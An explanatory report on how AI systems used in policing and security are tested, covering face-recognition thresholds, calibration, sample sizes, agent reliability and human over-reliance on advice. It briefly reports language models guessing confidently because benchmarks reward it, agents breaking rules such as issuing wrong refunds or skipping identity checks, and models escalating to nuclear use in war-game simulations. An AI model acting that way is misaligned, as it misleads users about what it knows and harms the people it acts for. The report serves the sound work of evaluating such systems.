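The published totals do not include people on the list who walked past without triggering an alert, so the detection rate is unknown. A headline accuracy figure can hide such misses. In Essex, live cameras scanned 383,356 faces and raised 61 alerts, one of them false. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gives this as 99.9997 percent accuracy. Cameras that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 99.98 percent of the same faces.

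### The size of the database

A retrospective search compares one picture with everyone in the database, which creates many more chances for a false match. Suppose pictures of two different people score above the threshold once in a million comparisons. A search of 10 million faces then returns about 10 false candidates on average, whether or not the culprit is in the database. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of getting no false candidates is about 1 in 22,000. Databases of this size exist. The US standards institute, NIST (2021), ran test searches against photographs of 12 million people. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs.

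Forensic scientists deal with this using a likelihood ratio, as *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023) describes. They take the probability of the evidence if both pictures show the same person and divide it by its probability if they show different people. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of identity before the search gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose the search finds the culprit 90 percent of the time when his picture is in the database, and there is an even chance that it is. The likelihood ratio for a match is then 0.9/0.000001 = 900,000. Before the search, the odds that any particular person among the 10 million is the culprit are about 1 to 20 million. After a match, they are 900,000/20,000,000 = 0.045, or a probability of about 4 percent. If the database held only 1,000 people, with the same even chance that the culprit was one of them, the probability would be 99.8 percent. The software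 and the score could be identical in both cases, so a prosecutor who told a jury only about the ratio of 900,000 would badly mislead them.

### Choosing a threshold

The National Physical Laboratory ran its test searches against a database of about 180,000 images, some for people in the database and others for people who were not. The last column of the table below is our own calculation, which applies the formula for w and assumes that 1 in 10 of the people police search for is in the database.

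| Threshold | Correct result when the person is in the database | False result when the person is not | Share of results wrong if 1 in 10 is in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 54% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 75% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 finds nearly all of the missing 8 percent, but a third of the searches for people who aren't in the database then return a false match. Police searches would probably be less accurate at the same settings, because the laboratory's photographs were generally good and the national database is about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's.

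Testing can fill in a table like this but cannot show which row to choose. A NIST presentation describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets "to implement a policy". The policy can be written as a formula. Let M be the harm from missing a real target, F the harm from a false alert and p the probability that this alert is real. Raising the alert does less expected harm than staying silent when p · M is greater than (1 − p) · F, which means when

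p > F / (F + M)

If missing an armed man is nine times as bad as stopping an innocent one, the system should raise an alert at any probability above 10 percent. No test can determine how bad each error is. Lungu and Johnson, two researchers at the University of Virginia, point out that medicine makes such trade-offs explicit, while in policing vendors or agencies often set the threshold quietly.

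Britain's police chiefs raised the match threshold in September 2024, after learning that false matches on the national database were more common for some groups than others. The change greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey report that the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent, and that the chiefs reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about losing leads. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the reporters which threshold is now in use.

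The fall from 56 to 14 percent is in the share of searches that returned candidates, not the share that found the culprit. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only 8 percent of the correct results. If true matches in police searches scored as high as they did in that test, most of the lost results were false, but if blurred CCTV pictures gave true matches much lower scores, many were real leads. The chiefs could have found out by rerunning old searches in which investigators had since established who the culprit was.

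Forces also set different match thresholds. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use 0.64 for live facial recognition, and South Wales officers need "a full rationale" to go lower, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Essex has used 55, but its software came from a different supplier, so these numbers don't show which force is stricter.

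### Calibration

The rule for choosing a threshold works only if p is a real probability. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. For face comparison, *FairCal* (2021) gives the definition

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

where Y = 1 means that the two pictures show the same person and C is the model's stated confidence. To get there from raw scores, engineers take pairs of pictures for which they know the answer and fit a curve. If 700 of 1,000 pairs scoring about 0.6 are true matches, the curve turns a score of 0.6 into 70 percent.

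A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If 1 percent of vehicles in a region are hostile, a model that gives every vehicle a 1 percent probability of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help anyone pick out the hostile ones.

Calibration also depends on the base rate, which is how common true matches are. Suppose half of the pairs used to fit the curve were true matches, and the curve turns a certain score into 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. Police then use the system where only 1 comparison in 1,000 is a true match. The odds have to be rescaled:

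new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds) = 9 × (1/999) / 1 ≈ 0.009

So the same score now means a probability of about 0.9 percent, although the screen may still show 90. This correction is exact if only the base rate has changed (pure label shift), but the agency has to know the new base rate, and often it can only guess. If the cameras or the lighting have changed too, the whole curve may be wrong, and the engineers need new labelled pairs.

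Rob Watts, president of the supplier Corsight AI, told buyers in Biometric Update that police chasing an armed murderer would want to see relevant footage "even if the algorithm is only 90 percent sure". A buyer should ask what base rate that 90 percent assumes, meaning what share of the footage searched shows the wanted person.

### When the output is text

Language models give answers without a score. They typically choose each word at random, weighted by the probabilities they have computed. Suppose an analyst asks a model for the day of a planned meeting, and it gives "Tuesday" a probability of 70 percent and "Thursday" 30 percent. The model will then answer "Thursday" in about three runs out of ten. Engineers can reduce the randomness so that the software always picks the most likely word, but if that word is wrong, the answer will be wrong every time. The 70 percent measures how likely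 the text is to continue with "Tuesday", given the patterns in the training data, not how likely the meeting is to be on Tuesday.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that confident false answers result from how developers train and score language models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text, but some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern and cannot be worked out from other facts. The paper proves that if a calibrated model always answers, the share of such facts it gets wrong will be at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

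Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. However, most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model ranks higher if it always guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a target of 75 percent, a wrong answer would lose 3 points. A guess with probability p of being right would then score p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 75 percent.

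The argument explains why developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but it does not show how much of any particular system's error comes from that incentive. The penalty also works only if the model has some usable measure of its own uncertainty, and that measure may get worse on unfamiliar documents. Even so, an agency comparing two models should find out whether the tests rewarded guessing, because the model with the higher score may give more false answers.

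### How many clean trials are enough

Using any of these formulas requires error rates, and testers usually estimate them by counting mistakes. Sometimes there are none to count. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

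To show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials.

In November 2025 the Home Office tried live face recognition at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces, with no false alerts and two interventions, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition for immigration*. The upper bound on the false-alert rate is 3/7,500 = 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,500, which is well within the trial's target of 0.1 percent. Showing a rate as low as Western Australia's would have taken about 460,000 scans without a false alert.

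The target was lenient for a place where wanted people are so rare. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) records one three-day deployment that covered ten sailings and 2,038 faces without any alerts. A system that only just met the 0.1 percent target would have produced seven or eight false alerts over the whole trial, compared with two interventions.

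The rule of three also assumes that each trial is independent of the others, which is often untrue. At a threshold of 0.90, the National Physical Laboratory got no false results from 3,914 searches for people missing from the database, which seems to put the upper bound at 0.08 percent. But those searches used pictures of only 401 people, and a person with a lookalike in the database may produce a false match with every picture. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the laboratory's results at 0.80, where the false-positive rate was 2.7 percent, with a standard error, or typical sampling error, of 0.5 percentage points. Independent searches would have had a standard error of about 0.26 points, so the 3,914 searches gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If the same was true at 0.90, the upper bound rises to 0.3 percent.

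Video makes the problem worse. A drone filming at 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, and the same truck may appear in all of them.

Updates weaken the evidence further. Suppose an agency collects 5,000 independent labelled trials a month and its supplier replaces the model every three months. The agency will have 15,000 trials of each version and never reach 30,000. Trials of the old version are still useful if the new one behaves the same way, but D'Amour and colleagues' experiments showed that similar test scores don't establish that it does.

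Even 30,000 independent trials of an unchanged model support a claim only about the conditions tested. The Western Australia Police Force cites tests that found high accuracy "in controlled environments". The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, with surveillance images of people who are not cooperating. An agency that wants the same assurance for each of ten combinations of weather and lighting needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, 30,000 for each combination.

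### Simulation and staged use

Developers can reply that nobody has to collect all of this evidence in the field before using a system. If snow appears in 2 percent of drone footage, a tester would have to collect 1.5 million frames to get 30,000 with snow. A simulator can produce the snow frames directly, along with situations too dangerous to stage. Simulation is a good way to find failures, because testers can try to reproduce each one with a real camera, but it is a weaker way to show that failures are rare, because the upper bound on the failure rate applies only to simulated snow. If the simulator leaves out the glare from real snow, a detector could pass every trial and still fail on real footage. Testers can reduce this risk by recreating some real scenes in the simulator and checking that the model makes the same mistakes in both.

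Introducing a system in stages provides evidence from real conditions. An agency first runs the system alongside its existing methods without acting on its output, then acts on the output where mistakes are easy to correct, and widens its use only if the system continues to perform well. In the Western Australian trial, for example, nine errors in 1,380,882 scans put the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such errors at about 0.0011 percent, if the scans were independent. That is a far tighter bound than the laboratory test could give. Police could also measure missed targets by adding volunteers to the watchlist and asking them to walk past the cameras. If the system identified all of 300 different volunteers, the upper bound on the miss rate for people like them would be about 1 percent.

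Staged use works best when someone can find out soon after each output whether it was correct. A police officer can check a match by asking the person for identification. An armed force often cannot check a target after a strike, but it can test its detector in exercises, where it knows the position of every truck. The results will be less informative about how the detector will perform in a war, when the enemy is trying to hide its trucks.

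## Laboratory tests of models

In a laboratory, testers can change one condition, keep the others fixed and measure how much the model's performance drops. Field trials rarely allow this, because the light, the crowd and the camera angle all change at once.

### Image models

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new set of test photographs, ImageNetV2, by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the original ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the original test was still a good guide to which model was better, but it overstated how often any of them would be right.

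Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways, including fog, motion blur and heavy compression, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, classifies about 76 percent of the clean photographs correctly but only about 39 percent of the damaged ones. This is a clear case of brittleness, because the milder damage would hardly affect a person's accuracy.

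WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring changes in conditions. A model that looked for tumours in tissue slides was right 93 percent of the time at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70 percent at a new one. Another model, which classified buildings and land use in satellite images, was right about 53 percent of the time overall on images from later years, but only about 32 percent of the time in the region where it did worst, Africa.

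Large pretrained models have since closed much of the gap. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and an older network both scored 76 percent on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, CLIP scored 72 percent and the older network 33 percent. By 2025 Meta's DINOv3 scored about 88 percent on ImageNet and 79 percent on ObjectNet. Errors on ImageNet-C are usually scaled so that AlexNet, an early network, has an error of 100. On that scale, ResNet-50 has an error of 77 and DINOv3 about 20.

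But DINOv3 still loses about seven points on ImageNetV2, where the only change is a new batch of photographs. These tests also use mostly ordinary colour photographs, so they show little about how models perform on thermal or radar images.

### NIST's tests of face search

NIST runs face-search algorithms from many suppliers on the same pictures. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, taken under fairly well-controlled conditions. It also used harder pictures: 3.2 million webcam images, 2.5 million photographs by journalists and amateurs, and 200,000 side views. In NIST's tests of that period, the algorithms' error rates in a single scenario ranged from a few tenths of 1 percent to more than 50 percent.

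The best algorithms now make very few errors on good photographs. By early 2023 NIST had evaluated more than 300 algorithms. One from Idemia, a French supplier, correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in the category with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a year later an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of matches at a fixed false-positive rate. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims that it placed first in every type of mugshot search in the latest round and has cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. These are a supplier's claims about its own product, and a percentage cut does not show how many errors remain.

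NIST's best-known study of demographic differences, also from 2019, tested 189 algorithms. In comparisons of one photograph with another, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Women had more false matches than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data partly caused the gap in the others. In searches of US mugshots, Black women had the highest rate of false positives, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups.

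A supplier's good results in NIST's tests do not show that the version a police force uses works well. ID Tech Wire listed the German company Cognitec among the suppliers with exceptional results in 2024. Cognitec also makes the software used in Britain's Police National Database, and that version had serious problems.

### British tests of police algorithms

The National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software on photographs of 401 volunteers. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. The demographic differences appeared in searches for people not in the database. The table gives the share of these searches that returned a false match.

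| Threshold | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the differences in false-match rate by ethnicity, sex and age were all statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The rate was 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those aged 42 and over. At 0.85 the laboratory found too few false matches to establish a difference, and at 0.90 it found no false matches.

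However, the highest threshold, 0.90, produced a different inequality. Among volunteers who were in the database, the software found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers, 91 percent of the white volunteers and 87 percent of the Black volunteers. A force that raises its threshold to reduce false matches therefore misses more real matches in some groups than in others.

The people that police search for also affect who appears among the false matches. The laboratory reweighted its results at 0.70 to reflect the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. Asian men made up 7 percent of arrests but 27 percent of false top matches, while white men made up 69 percent of arrests and 29 percent of false top matches. Black women's share of false top matches fell from 37 percent to 9 percent because police arrest relatively few of them. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched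 for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same photographs. At thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no false matches. Results differed between demographic groups only outside that range. At a much lower threshold, where 5 percent of searches returned a false match, false matches differed significantly only by age. At a much higher threshold, the algorithm found 95 percent of Black men and 90 percent of Black women.

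Because only the software changed, this comparison is strong evidence that gaps as large as those in the table are avoidable. It is weaker evidence about police searches, because the photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and a perfect score means the test was too easy to find the algorithm's limits. The laboratory warns that poorer images may need a different threshold. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says the new algorithm can run at settings with no significant demographic variation, which is true of the photographs tested. The Home Office also promised operational tests, which could show whether the same settings work on CCTV images.

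The latest laboratory results are for live cameras. In 2022 the same volunteers each walked about ten times past police cameras in London and Cardiff, in ordinary crowds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the kind of software that Essex Police use by running it on the recordings. With a watchlist of 180,000 faces and a threshold of 55, the software recognised the volunteers on 89 percent of their walks. When the volunteers were not on the watchlist, 0.17 percent of their walks caused a false alert. The laboratory estimates that a watchlist of 18,000 would cut this to about 0.018 percent, or 1 in 5,700 walks.

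At thresholds of 50 and below, false alerts differed significantly by ethnicity and sex. At 50, Black women caused a false alert on 2.7 percent of their walks, while white volunteers caused none. At 55, the differences were no longer significant, and the laboratory classed the software as equitable. But that setting produced only seven false alerts, from three people. The published rates imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, who caused a false alert on half of her walks. With so few people affected, the test could easily have missed a real difference between groups.

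The laboratory's verdict at a threshold of 50 also depends on the length of the watchlist. The College of Policing, which sets standards for British forces, suggests a false-alert rate below 1 in 1,000. With 18,000 faces on the list, the estimated rate is 1 in 1,900 for all the volunteers together but about 1 in 375 for Black women, so the laboratory classed the software as not equitable. With 1,800 faces, every estimated rate is a tenth as high, and the laboratory classed the software as equitable at the same threshold. Black women would still have a far higher rate of false alerts than anyone else, but it would meet the guideline.

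Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, an official summary of the test, notes that the laboratory examined thresholds of 50, 55 and 63. It reports no significant differences at 55 and 63 but omits the significant difference at 50, so a police force that read only the summary would not learn at what threshold the problem starts.

Recognition rates also varied with time and place. The software recognised volunteers on 84 percent of walks down Oxford Street on 7 July and 91 percent a week later. Different volunteers took part on the two days, which may explain some of the change. The variation across all five days was statistically significant and slightly larger than the variation between demographic groups. All five days were bright and sunny, so the test did not cover rain, winter or night.

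Police forces can also rely on a test of the wrong algorithm. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, had justified a threshold of 0.6 with the laboratory's earlier tests of NEC's software.

### Reliability of AI agents

Language models need different tests because they can give different answers to the same question. This matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks in many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents became more dependable as they became more capable.

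The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24.

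Each agent attempted every task five times with identical instructions. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models where they could. They then changed one thing at a time, by rewording each instruction in five ways, giving tools a 20 percent chance of failing, or changing details such as date formats and data field names. They scored the results on four dimensions.

Consistency measures whether repeated runs produce the same result. If p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, its outcome consistency on that task is

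(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The formula gives consistent failure a high score because users can learn which tasks not to give the agent. Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money in each run.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy after a change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 60 percent when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.75.

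Predictability compares the agent's confidence with its results. After each task the agent gives a confidence c between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The score is

1 − average of (c − y)²

The researchers also separated calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures.

For safety, another language model read the records of each run and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. The score is

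1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

If an agent breaks a rule in 2 percent of tasks with an average severity of 0.5, its safety score is 0.99. Such a high score could hide a rare disaster, so Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and average only the other three dimensions to get their overall reliability score.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability rose much less, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Inconsistency was a large part of the problem. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order from one attempt to the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

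Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. They had more trouble with reworded instructions, and several models lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA even though the meaning hadn't changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm on τ-bench because that benchmark allows only a few valid actions, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can lead the agent to a completely different search. Intelligence research is more like GAIA in this respect.

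Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. An analyst might therefore know that an agent is right about four times in five without being able to tell which answers to check. The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

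The study covers only two sets of tasks, one of them very small, and uses a single software setup for each. Most agents scored close to the maximum for handling faults and changed formats, which limited how much the overall score could rise. That limit cannot explain the poor results for consistency, which had plenty of room to improve. The tests did not include deliberate attacks, so a security agency should expect its AI agents to face harder conditions than those tested.

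Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because equally accurate agents can fail in different ways. Of two agents with 80 percent accuracy, one may always fail on the same tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time, and the first is much easier to use safely. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that was always right would need no separate measures, since it would also be consistent and predictable, but they note that current agents are far from perfect.

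### Half the time and four times in five

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a range of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate is at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (May 2026). METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

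The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that the figure for the same model at an 80 percent success rate is 3 hours 6 minutes. That is about a fifth of the headline length.

By a rough calculation, a security agency that needed a 99 percent success rate might have to limit the model to tasks of about four minutes. On METR's type of curve, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles. Going from 50 to 80 percent success raises the odds from 1 to 4 and shortens the task by a factor of about 5.2, or 2.4 halvings. A 99 percent success rate means odds of 99, which would take about 7.9 halvings from the 16-hour task length at 50 percent. This extrapolates a long way from two points, so the four minutes could be badly wrong. Still, an agency can tell little from the 16-hour headline figure about how long a task it could leave to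 the model unchecked.

### Simulated military crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had each of five language models play eight imaginary countries at once. The models chose from a list of actions that ran from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

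Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured how much models' advice varied. They gave five models the same military crisis repeatedly, let them answer in free text and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. All five were inconsistent, sometimes recommending courses of action that had almost nothing in common. They then set the models' randomness to zero and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most models, rewording could cause more variation than the randomness had. A staff officer could therefore get different advice by phrasing the question differently, even from a model set to give its most likely answer every time.

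These models are now old, but Rabanser and colleagues found the same sensitivity to wording in some much newer models on civilian tasks. Variation is not always a fault, since experienced officers also disagree about crises. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly in the particular actions they chose. Variation becomes dangerous when a user, unlike an officer who consults several colleagues, sees only one answer and assumes the model would always give it.

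Newer models have not always been more cautious in simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 nuclear crisis games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply in games with one. Payne wrote the rules and designed the games around a nuclear crisis, so the 95 percent figure is not an estimate of what a model would advise in a real crisis. The deadline effect is more worrying for a military user, because a force that tested a model only in exercises without deadlines would have seen only its more restrained behaviour.

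### From the laboratory to the field

The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithms. Its reports explicitly exclude the officers who review matches, who may remove many of the errors or add some of their own. Volunteers in the live-camera test were told not to look down at their phones as they approached, and they had no reason to hide, whereas a wanted person may look down or try to hide. The laboratory has also tested every algorithm since 2022 on images and recordings from that year. This makes the comparisons fair, but the tests don't account for newer cameras or for how much the people in police databases have aged.

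Laboratory tests also depend on testers choosing the right conditions to vary. In their survey of AI governance, Jiang and colleagues conclude that current evaluation methods do not adequately reflect the risks of real use. Even within one laboratory, results can vary greatly between models and questions. On HalluLens, a 2025 test of how often language models make things up, leading models gave false answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, according to War on the Rocks. When asked about things that do not exist, they invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but an average across such tests would be of little use to an agency that needs to know how a model handles the agency's own documents.

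An agency could test models itself on its own material, asking each question several times and in different wordings. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon cannot do this independently at the scale needed and relies on vendors' benchmarks. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy nevertheless requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release.

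## Experiments on the people who check AI outputs

Agencies that use fallible models usually promise that a person will review each output before anyone acts on it. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether such review works, mostly by giving volunteers advice that is sometimes wrong and seeing what they do with it.

Reviewers sometimes accept a machine's advice without good reason, which is called automation bias. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both human and machine failures, including an error in the automated identification system and an established practice of defaulting to its settings. Reviewers can also reject a machine's advice without good reason, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026),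 in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

A reviewer who accepts 95 percent of a system's outputs may be biased, or the system may be very accurate. To find out which, an experimenter asks for the reviewer's own answer first, then gives advice that is right or wrong at random and lets the reviewer change the answer. If the reviewer changes a right answer to match wrong advice, that is evidence of automation bias. Keeping a wrong answer after right advice is evidence of aversion to the system's advice, although the reviewer may simply be overconfident.

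### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment of this kind with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by looking at its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds, in which some features were partly or completely hidden.

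In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also described the source as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. In the other rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. The measure of background combined factual knowledge, practical experience and how much people had heard about AI. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their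 understanding. If they are right, a short introductory course could make staff rely on AI more than no course at all. But few participants had expert-level background, and only 25 people in the study answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The curve also measures reliance rather than automation bias, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice from an extensively tested source. Those who had done well in practice changed their answers less often.

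In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows the results for AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Members of the public | West Point cadets |
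|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be responsible but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the survey three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI errors.

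The last row is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to automation bias, but they define following advice as changing an answer to match it. Their count of rejected advice therefore probably includes people who had the right answer from the start and kept it. The advice was right in about half of the trials, so the figures, taken literally, would mean that participants rejected right advice about nine times out of ten.

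Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. Officers should care about a system's test record, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the description could not help anyone catch an error.

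### Judging faces after seeing the verdict

In face matching, a person looks at two photographs and decides whether they show the same individual. When the faces are of strangers, people typically make mistakes on 20 to 30 percent of pairs in laboratory tests. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some saw an earlier verdict on each pair, which influenced their ratings by a similar amount whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that an algorithm's verdict had more influence when masks made the faces harder to compare.

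Border officers and police often work quickly, so Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested the effect of time pressure. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer and then gave a final answer. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

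Participants judged 65.3 percent of the pairs correctly on their own and 78.9 percent with the system's help. But even with help, they made nearly three times as many mistakes as the system would have made alone. By a rough calculation from the published figures, correct advice led them to fix about half of their own mistakes. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31 to 45 percent, depending on the viewing time, so wrong advice was only somewhat less persuasive than correct advice.

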